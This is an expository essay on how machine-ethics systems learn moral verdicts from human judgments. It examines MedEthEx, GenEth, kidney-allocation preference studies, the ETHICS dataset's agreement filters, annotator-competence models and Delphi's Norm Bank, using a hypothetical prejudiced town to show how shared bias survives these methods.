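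An ethicist also makes much of the moral judgment before the learning starts, by deciding whether a refusal is fully autonomous. A refusal based on long-standing religious belief counts as autonomous, while one based on irrational fear does not. If ethicists at a hospital in the second town shared their neighbours' low opinion of hill people, they might score a townsman's refusal as conviction and a hill patient's identical refusal as superstition. The program would apply its rule without error, and doctors would press hill patients harder than anyone else.

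Expert consensus also changes. Anderson and colleagues note that the principle of respect for autonomy reflects a recent shift away from paternalism in medicine. Before that shift, experts would presumably have agreed that doctors could press patients much harder, and the program could have learned that rule just as well.

### GenEth and its five ethicists

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe a more general system that starts with no list of duties. An ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter, scores them and says which action is better. In one set of examples, a car should take control from a driver who is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason, but not from one who is rushing a passenger to hospital. A feature for preventing imminent harm distinguishes the two cases.

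If two cases have the same scores and opposite verdicts, GenEth reports a contradiction. An ethicist who stands by both verdicts must then name a further feature or use a finer scale. A resident of the second town, for example, would have to say why hill people are different from people from the coast. He could answer that hill people spoil the peace of the street, and GenEth would add that as a feature. This is a useful test of consistency, but GenEth cannot judge whether a feature should be included. The prejudice would at least be in writing, so somebody from outside the town could object to it.

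To test GenEth, Anderson and Anderson gave 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project. The questions covered reminders to take medicine, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and driving. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the system's. In every dilemma, at least three of the five ethicists gave the same answer as the system.

The project's own ethicist agreed with all 28 of GenEth's answers. The other ethicists agreed with it in 95 of 112 judgments, or 85%. GenEth had also trained on 60% of the questions, so only about 11 tested it on anything new. The ethicists disagreed with it most about refusals of treatment. That was also the subject of MedEthEx, for which Anderson and colleagues had relied on a consensus.

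Anderson and Anderson expect that agreement would rise if they reworded the questions to make the ethical features clearer. It probably would, but partly because the panel would then be judging each case by the system's categories. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers' verdicts change with the wording of a case, so higher agreement after rewording would be weak evidence that the rule had improved.

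The panel test is good evidence that GenEth's rules match what several ethicists think, but it can't detect a mistake that ethicists share. The Andersons' way of choosing cases makes such a mistake harder to notice. They hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. This is a sensible safety rule, but it also means that if a few ethicists come to doubt the accepted answer, the system drops the case instead of learning from them. Others have continued to work on advice for hospitals, including Meier, Hein and colleagues, whose algorithm *METHAD* comes from the Technical University of Munich.

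### Correcting the public's verdicts

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg are less willing to leave the verdicts to experts. A hospital's ethics committee often has too little time to read the files, may listen to some members more than others, and can have different values from the people it serves. The public also pays for public hospitals, and they think this gives it some right to have its values represented. But they accept that the public is often misinformed, confused or biased, so they want to keep its values and remove those faults. They call the result "artificial improved democracy".

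The idea comes from Roderick Firth's ideal observer, who knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, has no favourites or distorting passions, judges like cases alike, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth held that calling an act wrong means that such an observer would disapprove of it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg make the weaker claim that the observer's disapproval is evidence that an act is wrong. They require the observer to be informed, rational and impartial, the opposites of the faults they want to remove. Rawls looked for real people who judged well on real occasions, but an ideal observer is hypothetical, so somebody has to predict its verdict.

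An ideal observer also needs to know which features of a case matter. Distinguishing murder from self-defence makes sense, but disapproving of a killing only if the victim is bald would be arbitrary. Firth's conditions don't list the relevant features, and philosophers who have proposed lists disagree, so Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg decided to ask people which ones matter.

Their test case is the shortage of kidneys for transplant. About 100,000 Americans were waiting for one when they wrote. They first ask members of the public, doctors and hospital administrators which facts about a patient should and should not influence who gets a kidney. Then they edit the answers by merging duplicates, clarifying vague descriptions and adding features that ethicists have proposed. They admit that editing can introduce their own biases, so new participants check the list and can add or remove items.

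The vast majority of people in the early surveys said race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, politics, wealth and reliance on government assistance should not count. Nearly everyone wanted urgency, waiting time and the chance of success to count. They disagreed about mental health, criminal records and the number of dependants.

The researchers then ask participants to choose between two patients when some features favour one and some favour the other. Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer (2020), in *AI Methods in Bioethics*, give the example of a 34-year-old who has two dependants and used to have three alcoholic drinks a day, and a 46-year-old who has one dependant and didn't drink. People seem to be better at saying which features matter than how much they matter, so the researchers have to infer the weights from people's choices. On the project's website, participants could also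 choose to toss a coin, which shows what differences they think are too small to matter.

Finally, the researchers fit a model to each participant's choices. Later kidney studies used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every feature a weight:

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = Σ β_F (A_F − B_F)

P(A) and P(B) are the chances that the participant picks patient A or patient B, A_F and B_F are the patients' values on feature F, and β_F is the weight the participant gives that feature. Suppose a participant's choices imply a weight of 0.5 for each child, −0.05 for each year of age and −1.2 for coming from the hill villages. Patient A is 34, has two children and comes from the hill villages. Patient B is 46, has one child and comes from the town. The weighted differences between A and B add up to 0.5 + 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.1, so A's chance of being picked is slightly below one half.

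Suppose the participant, like nearly everyone else in the survey, says that where patients come from should make no difference. Skorburg and colleagues would change the model to ignore this feature. Without it the sum is 1.1, and A's chance rises to 75%. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg themselves doubt that people's moral reasons add up this simply. For instance, having several children may count in a patient's favour, but not if the patient has abused them.

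### Ignorance, confusion and postcodes

Removing a weight deals with a bias that appears in the model. To correct for ignorance, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose giving participants different amounts of information, from none to a great deal, and measuring how their choices change. The model can then predict what a badly informed participant would have chosen with more facts. This generalises Justice Marshall's conjecture about the death penalty. They count the informed verdict as better, or at least closer to the participant's real values, if the participant agrees the new information is relevant.

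Confusion is harder to measure. One proposed test is to show participants pairs of patients who differ in three, six or nine features. If a participant gives great weight to a patient's drinking when there are nine features to compare, but not when there are three, the participant may be overwhelmed. The extra weight may also be reasonable, because the other six features could change what the drinking means. To correct for the effects of wording and order, the model would predict the verdict of someone who had seen both versions.

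Survey designers can try to prevent bias by leaving race, religion and other forbidden features out of the patient descriptions. But Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that other features can reintroduce it. A postcode, for example, can indicate a patient's race and wealth. They suggest checking how often Black and white patients get the kidney when their other features are equal, and correcting any gap. They note that developers need data on race to do this, even if the model that makes the recommendations never receives it.

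A model that doesn't see race must treat two patients alike if they match on everything else, including postcode, so the check will show no gap even if the model's use of postcodes causes all the harm. The gap appears only if the developer compares patients from different postcodes, so somebody must decide that postcode is not a legitimate reason for the difference. That decision is easy for postcodes but harder for something like the hours a patient will be able to work.

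Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would give the corrected model to people like the surgeon who had to choose a recipient at 3 a.m. The model would be trained on hundreds of the surgeon's own earlier choices. The surgeon would still make the decision, but could be more confident if the model's answer matched their first thought, and would have a reason to stop and think if it didn't.

Developers can test how well such a model predicts the surgeon's real choices by leaving some of those choices out of the training data. They can't test its predictions of the corrected verdicts this way, because nobody has given those verdicts. At best, they can put some people in better conditions for judging and check whether the model predicted their answers. That takes fairly little effort if better conditions just mean a page of facts, but a lot if they mean hours of thought.

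Evans and colleagues tried to reduce that cost in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018). They proposed collecting many quick judgments and a few slow ones, then training a model to predict the slow ones. They gathered about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people, who made rough numerical estimates and judged whether political statements were true. But they concluded that their data had serious limitations and did not test the idea well. Neither task involved moral judgment, so whether quick moral verdicts can predict considered ones remains an open question.

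### The same patients, a few days later

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had not tried all of these corrections when they proposed them. The kidney research has made more progress with the earlier steps. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used people's choices to break ties in a kidney exchange, which swaps donors among patients whose own willing donors are not a match. Several later studies examined the more basic question of whether people's choices are steady enough to model.

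Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between two kidney patients at a time, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the 60 pairs came up in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. In the larger of two experiments, 52 people answered enough questions to be included. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals almost never changed their answer. On the three pairs that divided people, they gave something other than their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Five of the 52 were perfectly consistent.

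People don't seem to have changed their answers out of carelessness. On the pairs that divided people, they took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds on one pair, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer. They changed their minds most when their own weights made the two patients nearly equal. A rule that discarded hasty answers would therefore have missed most of the instability, and might have kept more of the unstable answers than of the stable ones.

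If these changes are independent errors by people with settled views, asking each question three times and keeping the majority answer would cut an error rate of 14% to about 5%. A developer could instead drop the unstable cases, as Rawls dropped verdicts that competent judges did not give consistently. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that close calls are the most informative about how a person weighs one feature against another. Without them, the model would have to guess in the cases where a doctor most needs advice.

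However, the changes may be more than slips. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed 80% of the time on average, compared with 73% for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from having only 60 answers to learn from, since models fitted to a simulated person who always followed a fixed rule agreed 89% of the time, but real people were still less consistent than that.

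A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), followed 404 people through three to five sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. Models trained on each person's own answers were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable group.

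Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and taken a shortcut, and if so, a developer should prefer their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a developer can't tell which happened from a record of choices, however long. The developer would also need to know people's reasons.

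This is a serious problem for a method that corrects verdicts, because correction requires knowing which of two verdicts is mistaken. The same study also gives a reason not to choose annotators for their consistency. People who considered more features were less consistent, so a developer who kept only the most consistent people would tend to keep those who considered the fewest features of each patient.

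Interviews can supply some of the missing reasons. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the public about their choices in allocating kidneys. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six were unsure of some of their answers. Ten used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent. MedEthEx's ethicists also used such rules. Most participants thought AI might be useful for these decisions, but 17 urged caution and substantial human oversight. Twenty interviews can't show how common any of this is, but they suggest that some people form their view of a case while explaining it, so their first answer is not yet the kind of verdict Rawls wanted.

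### Biases that nobody has named

Unlike choosing judges, the Duke team's method can correct an error that everyone shares, as long as people disown it. Suppose every participant is biased against patients of one race but says that race should not count. No selection among these participants would remove the bias. Skorburg and colleagues would find the weight on race and remove it, because they compare what people choose with what people say should guide the choice.

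Researchers also have to suspect that a feature matters, because they can measure its effect only by varying it. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, by Chan, Doyle and colleagues, reports a test of an influence that no list of forbidden features would have contained. Participants answered 14 questions, received a random assessment of their moral outlook that supposedly came from an AI, and then chose between the kidney patients in each of 20 pairs. Those told that they would care more about life expectancy favoured patients with more years to live. The false assessments had a stronger effect when they supposedly came from expert psychologists.

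That influence could also affect the surgeon at 3 a.m. A model's prediction of what the surgeon would think after calm reflection might itself change the surgeon's mind, even if the prediction is wrong. The surgeon's agreement would then be poor evidence that the model was right.

In the second town, people stand by their bias. Most residents will tell the researchers that coming from the hills should count against a patient, because the town's kidneys belong to the town's people. The researchers therefore treat hill origin as relevant, and their corrections don't remove it. The corrections may even make things worse, because a tired or confused resident sometimes chooses the hill patient by mistake, while a model without those lapses would apply the prejudice every time.

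Obesity may be a real example of the same problem, though a less clear one. Both studies of repeated choices included it as a patient feature. The larger one also gave the years of life each patient would gain and the chance of rejecting the kidney. If people still count obesity against a patient when those figures are equal, they can't be relying on the medical prospects the figures describe. They may be blaming the patient for being ill, which some people would defend, or they may just dislike fat people. The method can measure how much obesity affects their choices, but it would remove that effect only if they said obesity shouldn't count.

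A wider survey would help only partly. If the researchers in the second town also questioned people from the hills, someone would certainly say that a patient's village should make no difference. The feature would then move to the list of controversial ones, and the developer would at least know about it. But the rule that removed race requires a consensus against a feature, so each resident's model would go on counting the patient's village until somebody decided that the people from the hills were right.

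## Keeping only the labels annotators agree on, since 2020

The hospital projects took a great deal of work to cover a few kinds of decision. A developer who wants a model to judge everyday conduct needs tens of thousands of labels on many subjects, and can't interview every annotator about every answer. An easier alternative is an agreement filter, which drops any case on which too many annotators disagree.

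### How ETHICS chose its cases

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, kept only the labels annotators agreed on when they built ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples for testing language models. Four of its five parts draw on theories of justice, duty, virtue and well-being. The fifth, commonsense morality, has about 21,000 stories in which a narrator describes doing something, each labeled by whether the act was clearly wrong.

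The researchers recruited English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers had to pass a qualification test before they could write scenarios, but the test was meant to get well-written scenarios, not to find good moral judges. Other workers then relabelled the scenarios, and the researchers kept those that met certain rules. The researchers took the longer commonsense stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and used readers' votes as labels.

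| Part of ETHICS | People labelling each item | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|
| Justice, duty and short commonsense stories | 5 | At least 4 give the same answer |
| Virtue (does this trait fit the character?) | 3 | All 3 |
| Well-being (which event is more pleasant?) | 7 | A majority accepts the whole ranking |
| Long commonsense stories | At least 100 votes | 95% |

Much of the filtering happened before annotators voted on the labels. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and the death penalty, and removed Reddit posts that were highly political or sexual. They said they were not interested in having models classify ambiguous dilemmas. They also assumed normal circumstances, so breaking into a building counts as wrong even though a firefighter might have to do it.

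In return, they got a test that almost any English-speaking adult could mark. If a model says there is nothing wrong with kicking a dog, it is almost certainly mistaken, and markers can see that without settling a philosophical dispute. The best model they tested in 2020 averaged 71% on the ordinary test and 48% on a harder one. They meant the dataset to measure what models knew about ethics and thought it too small to teach them. But the Norm Bank, the collection used to train Delphi, later included the commonsense stories, according to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021).

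The researchers did not save the raw data, so nobody can look up which scenarios failed the filter, or how often a lone annotator objected to a label that passed. They did keep about 1,000 Reddit stories on which voters had split almost evenly, and tested whether models trained on agreed verdicts were less certain about these than about clear-cut stories. The models barely distinguished the two kinds. Given one of each, they were less certain about the contentious story 56% to 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

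### Rawls's easy cases

Rawls also preferred ordinary cases that are not especially difficult and, under his stability condition, dropped verdicts that competent judges disagreed about. But he applied that condition to people who had already inquired into the facts, heard both sides and had nothing to gain. ETHICS has to rely mostly on agreement, because an annotator who reads two sentences about an invented person has no facts to look into and no sides to hear.

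Rawls started with easy cases but meant to test his principles later on questions that still divided people. ETHICS has no such second stage, so how well a model answers questions about mercy killing, for example, doesn't affect its score.

Rawls also wanted judges from other times and places. Hendrycks and colleagues ran a small test of this kind, asking ten English-speaking workers in India to label each short commonsense story in the test set. The majority label matched the dataset's 93.9% of the time. The researchers take the remaining 6% as a sign of some cultural disagreement in one passage, but elsewhere suspect that idioms and misunderstandings explain much of it. The 93.9% figure overstates how far the two populations agree about morality in general, because the Indian workers saw only stories that had already passed the first filter. *JETHICS* (2025), a crowdsourced Japanese counterpart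 by other researchers, covers moral situations in Japan instead of testing whether Japanese annotators accept American labels.

One task in the justice part of ETHICS shows how annotators from one community can agree because they share a prejudice. Workers describe how someone usually treats another person and then give reasons for an exception, and annotators say whether each reason is reasonable. In the prejudiced second town, all five annotators would accept "because they come from the hills" as a reasonable ground for refusing a couple a room.

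### What later readers found

In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), who both trained as academic philosophers, relabelled 100 randomly chosen items from each of the parts on duty, virtue and well-being. They disagreed with 19% of the well-being labels. They also found that 17% of the well-being items and 8% of the duty items couldn't be answered properly without more context. They found that 18% of the duty items didn't test ethics, because knowing what is physically impossible was enough to get them right.

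The 19% is not a rate of moral error, because the well-being items are about which of two events a typical American would find more pleasant, and two philosophers can't judge that better than anyone else. This part also had the weakest agreement rule. The items with missing context are more informative. Most annotators must have given the same answer to them anyway, presumably because they filled the gap with the same assumption. Their agreement is then evidence of a shared habit of reading, and adding more annotators with the same habit would not reveal it.

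Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also object that the dataset's parts don't test the theories they are based on. Utilitarians need not think that only pleasure matters, and followers of every major theory can care about rules and character. This is a fair criticism of the dataset's design, but it doesn't affect the commonsense stories, which the two did not relabel.

In *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023) found that GPT-4 predicted the labels far better than earlier models, and concluded that learning common human values is not the hard part of AI ethics. That is probably right about values that nearly everyone in the sample shares, but the filter had removed the rest.

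Researchers still use ETHICS, mostly with more modest claims. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) used 2,000 of its items to measure whether social pressure pushes a model towards or away from the dataset's answers, which it explicitly did not treat as objective moral truth. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) used ETHICS together with the Norm Bank.

### A thousand cases and five annotators

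An example with 1,000 cases and invented error rates shows how much shared error an agreement filter can leave. On 900 ordinary cases, each annotator makes a mistake 10% of the time, independently of the others. The other 100 cases are about hill people, and 80% of annotators answer them wrongly because of a shared prejudice. If the developer collects one label per case, about 90 labels on ordinary cases and 80 on hill people will be wrong, or 17% of the total.

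Now suppose the developer asks five annotators about each case and keeps only the unanimous ones. On an ordinary case, all five are right with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so about 531 survive with the correct label. All five are wrong only once in 100,000 cases. On a case about hill people, all five are prejudiced with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so about 33 survive with the wrong label. The share of wrong labels is then

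33 / (531 + 33) ≈ 5.8%.

The filter has cut the error rate by about two thirds and removed almost all the noise, so nearly every remaining error comes from the prejudice the annotators share.

If 95% of annotators share the prejudice, 77 of the 100 cases about hill people pass the filter with the wrong label, and 12.7% of the remaining labels are wrong. The table compares these results with those of looser rules.

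| Rule | Wrong labels if 80% share the prejudice | Wrong labels if 95% share it |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator per case | 17.0% | 18.5% |
| Majority of five, all cases kept | 10.2% | 10.8% |
| At least four of five agree | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| All five agree | 5.8% | 12.7% |

In the last column, requiring all five annotators to agree instead of four makes the data worse. The annotators agree about hill people more often than about anything else, so the stricter rule throws out a larger share of ordinary cases than of prejudiced ones. With five annotators, this happens whenever more than 90% of annotators share the prejudice. Requiring ten annotators to agree unanimously would raise the share of wrong labels to 16%.

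A developer would not see this in the test results if the test cases had gone through the same filter. With 95% of annotators prejudiced, a model that had learned the prejudice perfectly would score almost 100% on a unanimous test set. A model that judged every case correctly would lose marks on cases involving hill people and score about 87%, so the developer would release the prejudiced model.

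So an agreement filter helps somewhat against a prejudice that a fair number of annotators reject, and works worst against prejudices that hardly any of them question. Nobody can tell from the labels alone which column of the table describes a real dataset.

### Competence inferred from agreement

Counting votes gives a careless annotator as much say as a careful one. There is a way to tell them apart without an answer key. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotators who disagree, traces it to a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method first guesses the correct labels, usually by taking the majority's. It then estimates how often each annotator departs from the guess, gives more weight to those who rarely do, and uses the weighted votes to revise the guess. It repeats these steps until the labels and the estimates stop changing.

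It may seem odd that this can work at all, but a little algebra explains it. Let pᵢ be the chance that annotator i is right on a yes-or-no question, and suppose that annotators make their mistakes independently. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

Aᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ), which gives 2Aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1).

Three annotators form three pairs, and the pairs' agreement rates are enough to solve for all three accuracies. If Ann and Bea agree 82% of the time, and each agrees with Carl 58% of the time, then Ann and Bea are right 90% of the time and Carl 60%. But accuracies of 10%, 10% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates. To choose between the two solutions, the developer has to assume that most annotators are right more often than not.

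Rawls refused to define competence by people's verdicts, because that would have made his argument circular. Dawid and Skene's method avoids simple circularity because agreement is evidence of accuracy when people's mistakes are independent. If their mistakes are correlated, the method can rate less competent people above more competent ones.

Suppose three residents of the second town label all 1,000 cases. Each independently mislabels 10% of the ordinary cases. Two are prejudiced and get every case about hill people wrong, while the third gets all of those right. The prejudiced pair agree with each other 84% of the time, and each agrees with the third resident 74% of the time. The equations then give an estimated accuracy of 91% for each prejudiced resident and 79% for the third, but their true accuracies are 81% and 91%. A developer who paid bonuses for estimated accuracy, or dismissed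 the lowest scorer, would be selecting for prejudice.

Anthropologists have used similar mathematics, called cultural consensus theory, since the 1980s. They ask members of a community which illnesses are contagious, for example, and use the agreement among the answers to estimate how well each person knows the local beliefs. Agreement is a sensible standard there because the anthropologists want to know what the community believes. ETHICS comes close to this when it tests whether a model can predict widespread moral judgments. Using the same labels as evidence of what is morally wrong is a problem.

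### What Condorcet's theorem needs

The best defence of trusting agreement is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and voters err independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, and with enough voters it is almost certain to be right. If annotators satisfied both conditions, an agreement filter and a competence score based on agreement would both deserve a lot of trust.

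The theorem doesn't require moral realism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it requires only a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, and a standard a society has constructed for itself could supply one. A verdict that people would keep after calm reflection could presumably supply one too.

Independence is much harder to get. In the first version of the example with 1,000 cases, an annotator is right 83% of the time on average, well over half. If mistakes were independent across all the cases, a majority of five would be wrong only 3.7% of the time. It is actually wrong 10.2% of the time, and with more annotators the figure stays at about 10%. When one annotator is wrong, the case is probably about hill people, which raises the chance that a second is wrong too from 17% to 43%.

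Considering the two kinds of case separately would restore independence, since annotators in the example err independently within each kind, but it would leave them competent on only one kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann that allows for cases where the available facts mislead most people. Under that theorem, a very large majority is only as likely to be right as the facts are to point to the right answer.

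Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, explain where independence usually fails. Condorcet's theorem requires the truth to be the latest common cause of the votes. In a courtroom, the jurors all respond to the same evidence, and if it is misleading, adding jurors won't help. Annotators likewise all respond to the same few sentences, so if a story leaves out that the narrator is a firefighter, a thousand readers will all miss it. They may also share schooling, a religion or stereotypes about hill people.

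A developer can reduce this dependence by recruiting annotators from very different backgrounds, because when such people agree, there are fewer explanations besides their being right. This supports Rawls's demand for judges from other times and places. Four English speakers on the same website in spring 2020 fall well short of that demand, though their agreement is still better evidence than one person's judgment.

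### Keeping the disagreement

Other researchers would rather keep the labels that the filter discards. In the 80% version of the example, the five annotators split four to one on about a third of all cases. In roughly 12% of those, the lone dissenter is right, nearly always about hill people. The vote count doesn't show which cases these are, but a record of how each annotator voted would show the same few people repeatedly dissenting on the same kind of case, a pattern that careless mistakes don't usually form.

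In 2022 Davani and colleagues trained one network to predict each annotator's label separately. Most of the network processes the text for all annotators, and a small final part for each annotator predicts that person's label. A developer can still take the majority of the predicted labels, but can also see how much they differ. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced the same year, also uses information about annotators' backgrounds. The developer specifies a jury, such as six townspeople and six hill people, and the model predicts how its members would vote.

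Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, tested how much there is to learn about individual annotators. They used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for the moral values expressed in them, such as care, loyalty or purity. The annotators were not judging right and wrong, but they still disagreed a good deal. One model ignored who had supplied each label. A second added a few numbers for each annotator's leaning towards each label, and a third gave each annotator a full set of weights. The researchers scored the models on F1, which has a maximum of 100 and is higher when a model finds the labels people gave without adding ones they didn't.

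| Model | Average F1 on individual annotators' labels |
|---|---|
| Ignores the annotator | 62.6 |
| Adds each annotator's leanings | 66.8 |
| Gives each annotator their own weights | 72.8 |

When Ren and colleagues combined the predictions for all 23 annotators and compared them with the combined human labels, the ranking changed. The first two models did about equally well and the third did clearly worse. Ren and colleagues think the third did worse partly because it had to guess how annotators would label tweets on subjects those annotators had never seen. So far, then, the most detailed model of who disagrees doesn't help a developer who needs one answer per case.

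Ren and colleagues conclude that the disagreement isn't just noise and that a model can learn it. Their scores support this but don't show that the disagreement reflects different moral outlooks. The second model performed about as well when the researchers replaced its learned leanings with a measure of how often each annotator used each label, so some annotators may just apply labels more freely than others. A model that accurately predicts every resident of the second town has learned both the landlady's view and her critic's.

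Keeping every label also keeps the noise. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that annotators gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. A lone dissenter might therefore have agreed with the majority if asked at another time. Asking the same people again, as the kidney researchers did, would help to separate real disagreement from noise.

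Some newer methods analyze groups of annotators instead of individuals. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how much they agree with one another and models each cluster's view before combining them. NUTMEG, a 2025 method that Xu and Jurgens describe, extends the older approach by estimating competence and correct labels separately for each group in the population. Hill people would no longer look incompetent for disagreeing with the town, although a hill villager who disagreed with other hill people still might.

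These methods show a developer that two groups disagree, but somebody still has to decide what a model should say when a landlady asks whether she may refuse the couple. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's judgments only moves the moral decisions into choices about who takes part, how to measure their views and which voting rule to use. Xu and Jurgens similarly found that fairness tests in the research they surveyed mostly describe how models treat different groups without setting a standard for how they should.

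An advantage of jury learning is that it makes one of those choices explicit. A jury of twelve townspeople would side with the landlady, but one with six hill people probably would not. However, the model can predict how hill people would vote only if some of them were annotators, and the developer in the second town might never have thought to ask them.

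## Delphi and the use of Rawls's procedure without his filters, 2021–2025

Delphi is a language model that predicts people's moral judgments of everyday situations. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and the University of Washington put it online in October 2021. Anyone could type in an act, such as ignoring a call from the boss during working hours, and get back a short verdict ("It's wrong"). *Delphi* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), the preprint describing the system, doesn't mention Rawls. A fuller account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), says that Rawls's 1951 article foreshadowed their method. The training data came from the same sources as before, so Rawls's filters can't have played much part in collecting it.

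### Where 1.7 million judgments came from

The researchers built their training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, by merging five existing datasets. The 2025 paper concentrates on four of them and leaves out Scruples.

| Dataset | What annotators did | Items in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Wrote rules of thumb about everyday situations and judged the acts in them | 1,449,134 |
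| Moral Stories | Wrote short stories containing a moral and an immoral act | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Picked the less ethical of two acts | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Frames | Marked whether social media posts were offensive | 28,242 |
| ETHICS (short commonsense stories) | Labelled acts as clearly wrong or not | 20,948 |

The total overstates how many separate judgments people made. Social Chemistry has about 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". The researchers took the act out of each rule, combined it with the situation that had prompted the rule, and turned some of the results into questions. They also generated false versions of the rules ("it is rude to protect the feelings of others") for the model to reject. On average, each rule became about five items. This is a sensible way to teach a model to handle different phrasings, but the items made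 from a rule still reflect only one annotator's opinion and repeat any mistakes in it.

Jiang and colleagues had no access to the original annotators but, based on the source papers, describe them as mainly educated, white Americans. Talat, Blix and colleagues add in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022) that all five datasets took at least some situations from Reddit and relied on Amazon Mechanical Turk workers for the judgments.

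Delphi began as T5, a general language model from Google with 11 billion parameters. A team that included several of Delphi's developers had already trained T5 further on common-sense questions. This helps because a model needs to have learned that live sockets are dangerous before it can judge the act of telling a child to touch one. Training on the Norm Bank then took about three days. Delphi learned to classify each situation as good, bad or up to the individual, and to describe it with a phrase such as "it's rude".

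The 2025 paper reports that Delphi's predictions match crowdworkers' judgments 92.8% of the time on cases held out of training. That score is the share of 1,000 answers that a majority of three crowdworkers called plausible. Calling an answer plausible after reading it is easier than giving the same answer independently, though an automatic comparison with the stored labels produced a similar score, 93.2%.

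On the same test GPT-4 scored 79.5%, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that models need explicit moral teaching. But GPT-3, an older model, went from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included 30 examples from the Norm Bank. Thirty examples are too few to teach much morality, so they probably taught GPT-3 how these annotators phrase things and what they count as worth condemning. Delphi had more than a million such examples to learn from.

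Delphi's performance also fell on questions that people wanted to ask. For the 2021 preprint, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,160 deliberately tricky questions from crowdworkers and early users. Human raters accepted 80.6% of Delphi's answers, compared with 75.8% for GPT-3 with examples.

### "Various people" in place of competent judges

According to the 2025 paper, Rawls envisioned presenting many moral scenarios to "various people" and looking for common patterns in their answers, which would reveal their underlying values. The researchers say he never did this because the technology of his time made it unrealistic, but that crowdsourcing now makes it possible.

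This is accurate about one part of the 1951 article. Rawls did want to start from verdicts on cases and look for principles that fit them, and he thought people of ordinary intelligence could judge well enough. But he spent much of the article on whose verdicts to use and how people should reach them, which the summary in the 2025 paper leaves out. It mentions that critics have doubted the competence of the judges in studies of this kind, but not that Rawls required judges to be competent.

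The table compares the Norm Bank with the four marks of a competent judge and the seven conditions for a considered judgment. Jiang and colleagues do not make this comparison, so the ratings are inferences from the published descriptions of the data.

| Rawls's requirement | In the Norm Bank | Grounds for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Probably met | Rawls asks for a normal amount, and most annotators were educated adults. |
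| Knowledge | Partly met | Annotators presumably knew everyday American life, but knew each case only from a short text. |
| Reasonableness | Ignored | The team had no evidence of how annotators handled arguments or their own leanings. |
| Sympathy | Ignored | The team had no check on whether annotators understood what the people in a case wanted. |
| Immunity from consequences | Mostly met | Anonymous workers had little to fear, except perhaps losing pay for unusual answers. |
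| No personal gain | Mostly met | Most situations concern strangers. |
| A real, ordinary conflict of interests | Partly met | The situations are ordinary and many began as real posts, but annotators judged fragments of text, and some contain no conflict. |
| Careful inquiry, with all sides heard | Ignored | Annotators had nobody to question. |
| Felt certainty | Ignored | An item records a situation and a verdict, not how sure the annotator was. |
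| Agreement at other times and places | Mostly ignored | ETHICS used an agreement filter but supplies about 1% of the items, and the annotators came mainly from one country in one period. |
| No conscious use of principles | Partly met | Few annotators would have applied a moral theory, but most items come from general rules that annotators wrote. |

The Norm Bank does best on the conditions that anonymous online work meets by default. It does worst on inquiry and sympathy, the requirements most likely to bring in information from outside the annotators' own circle.

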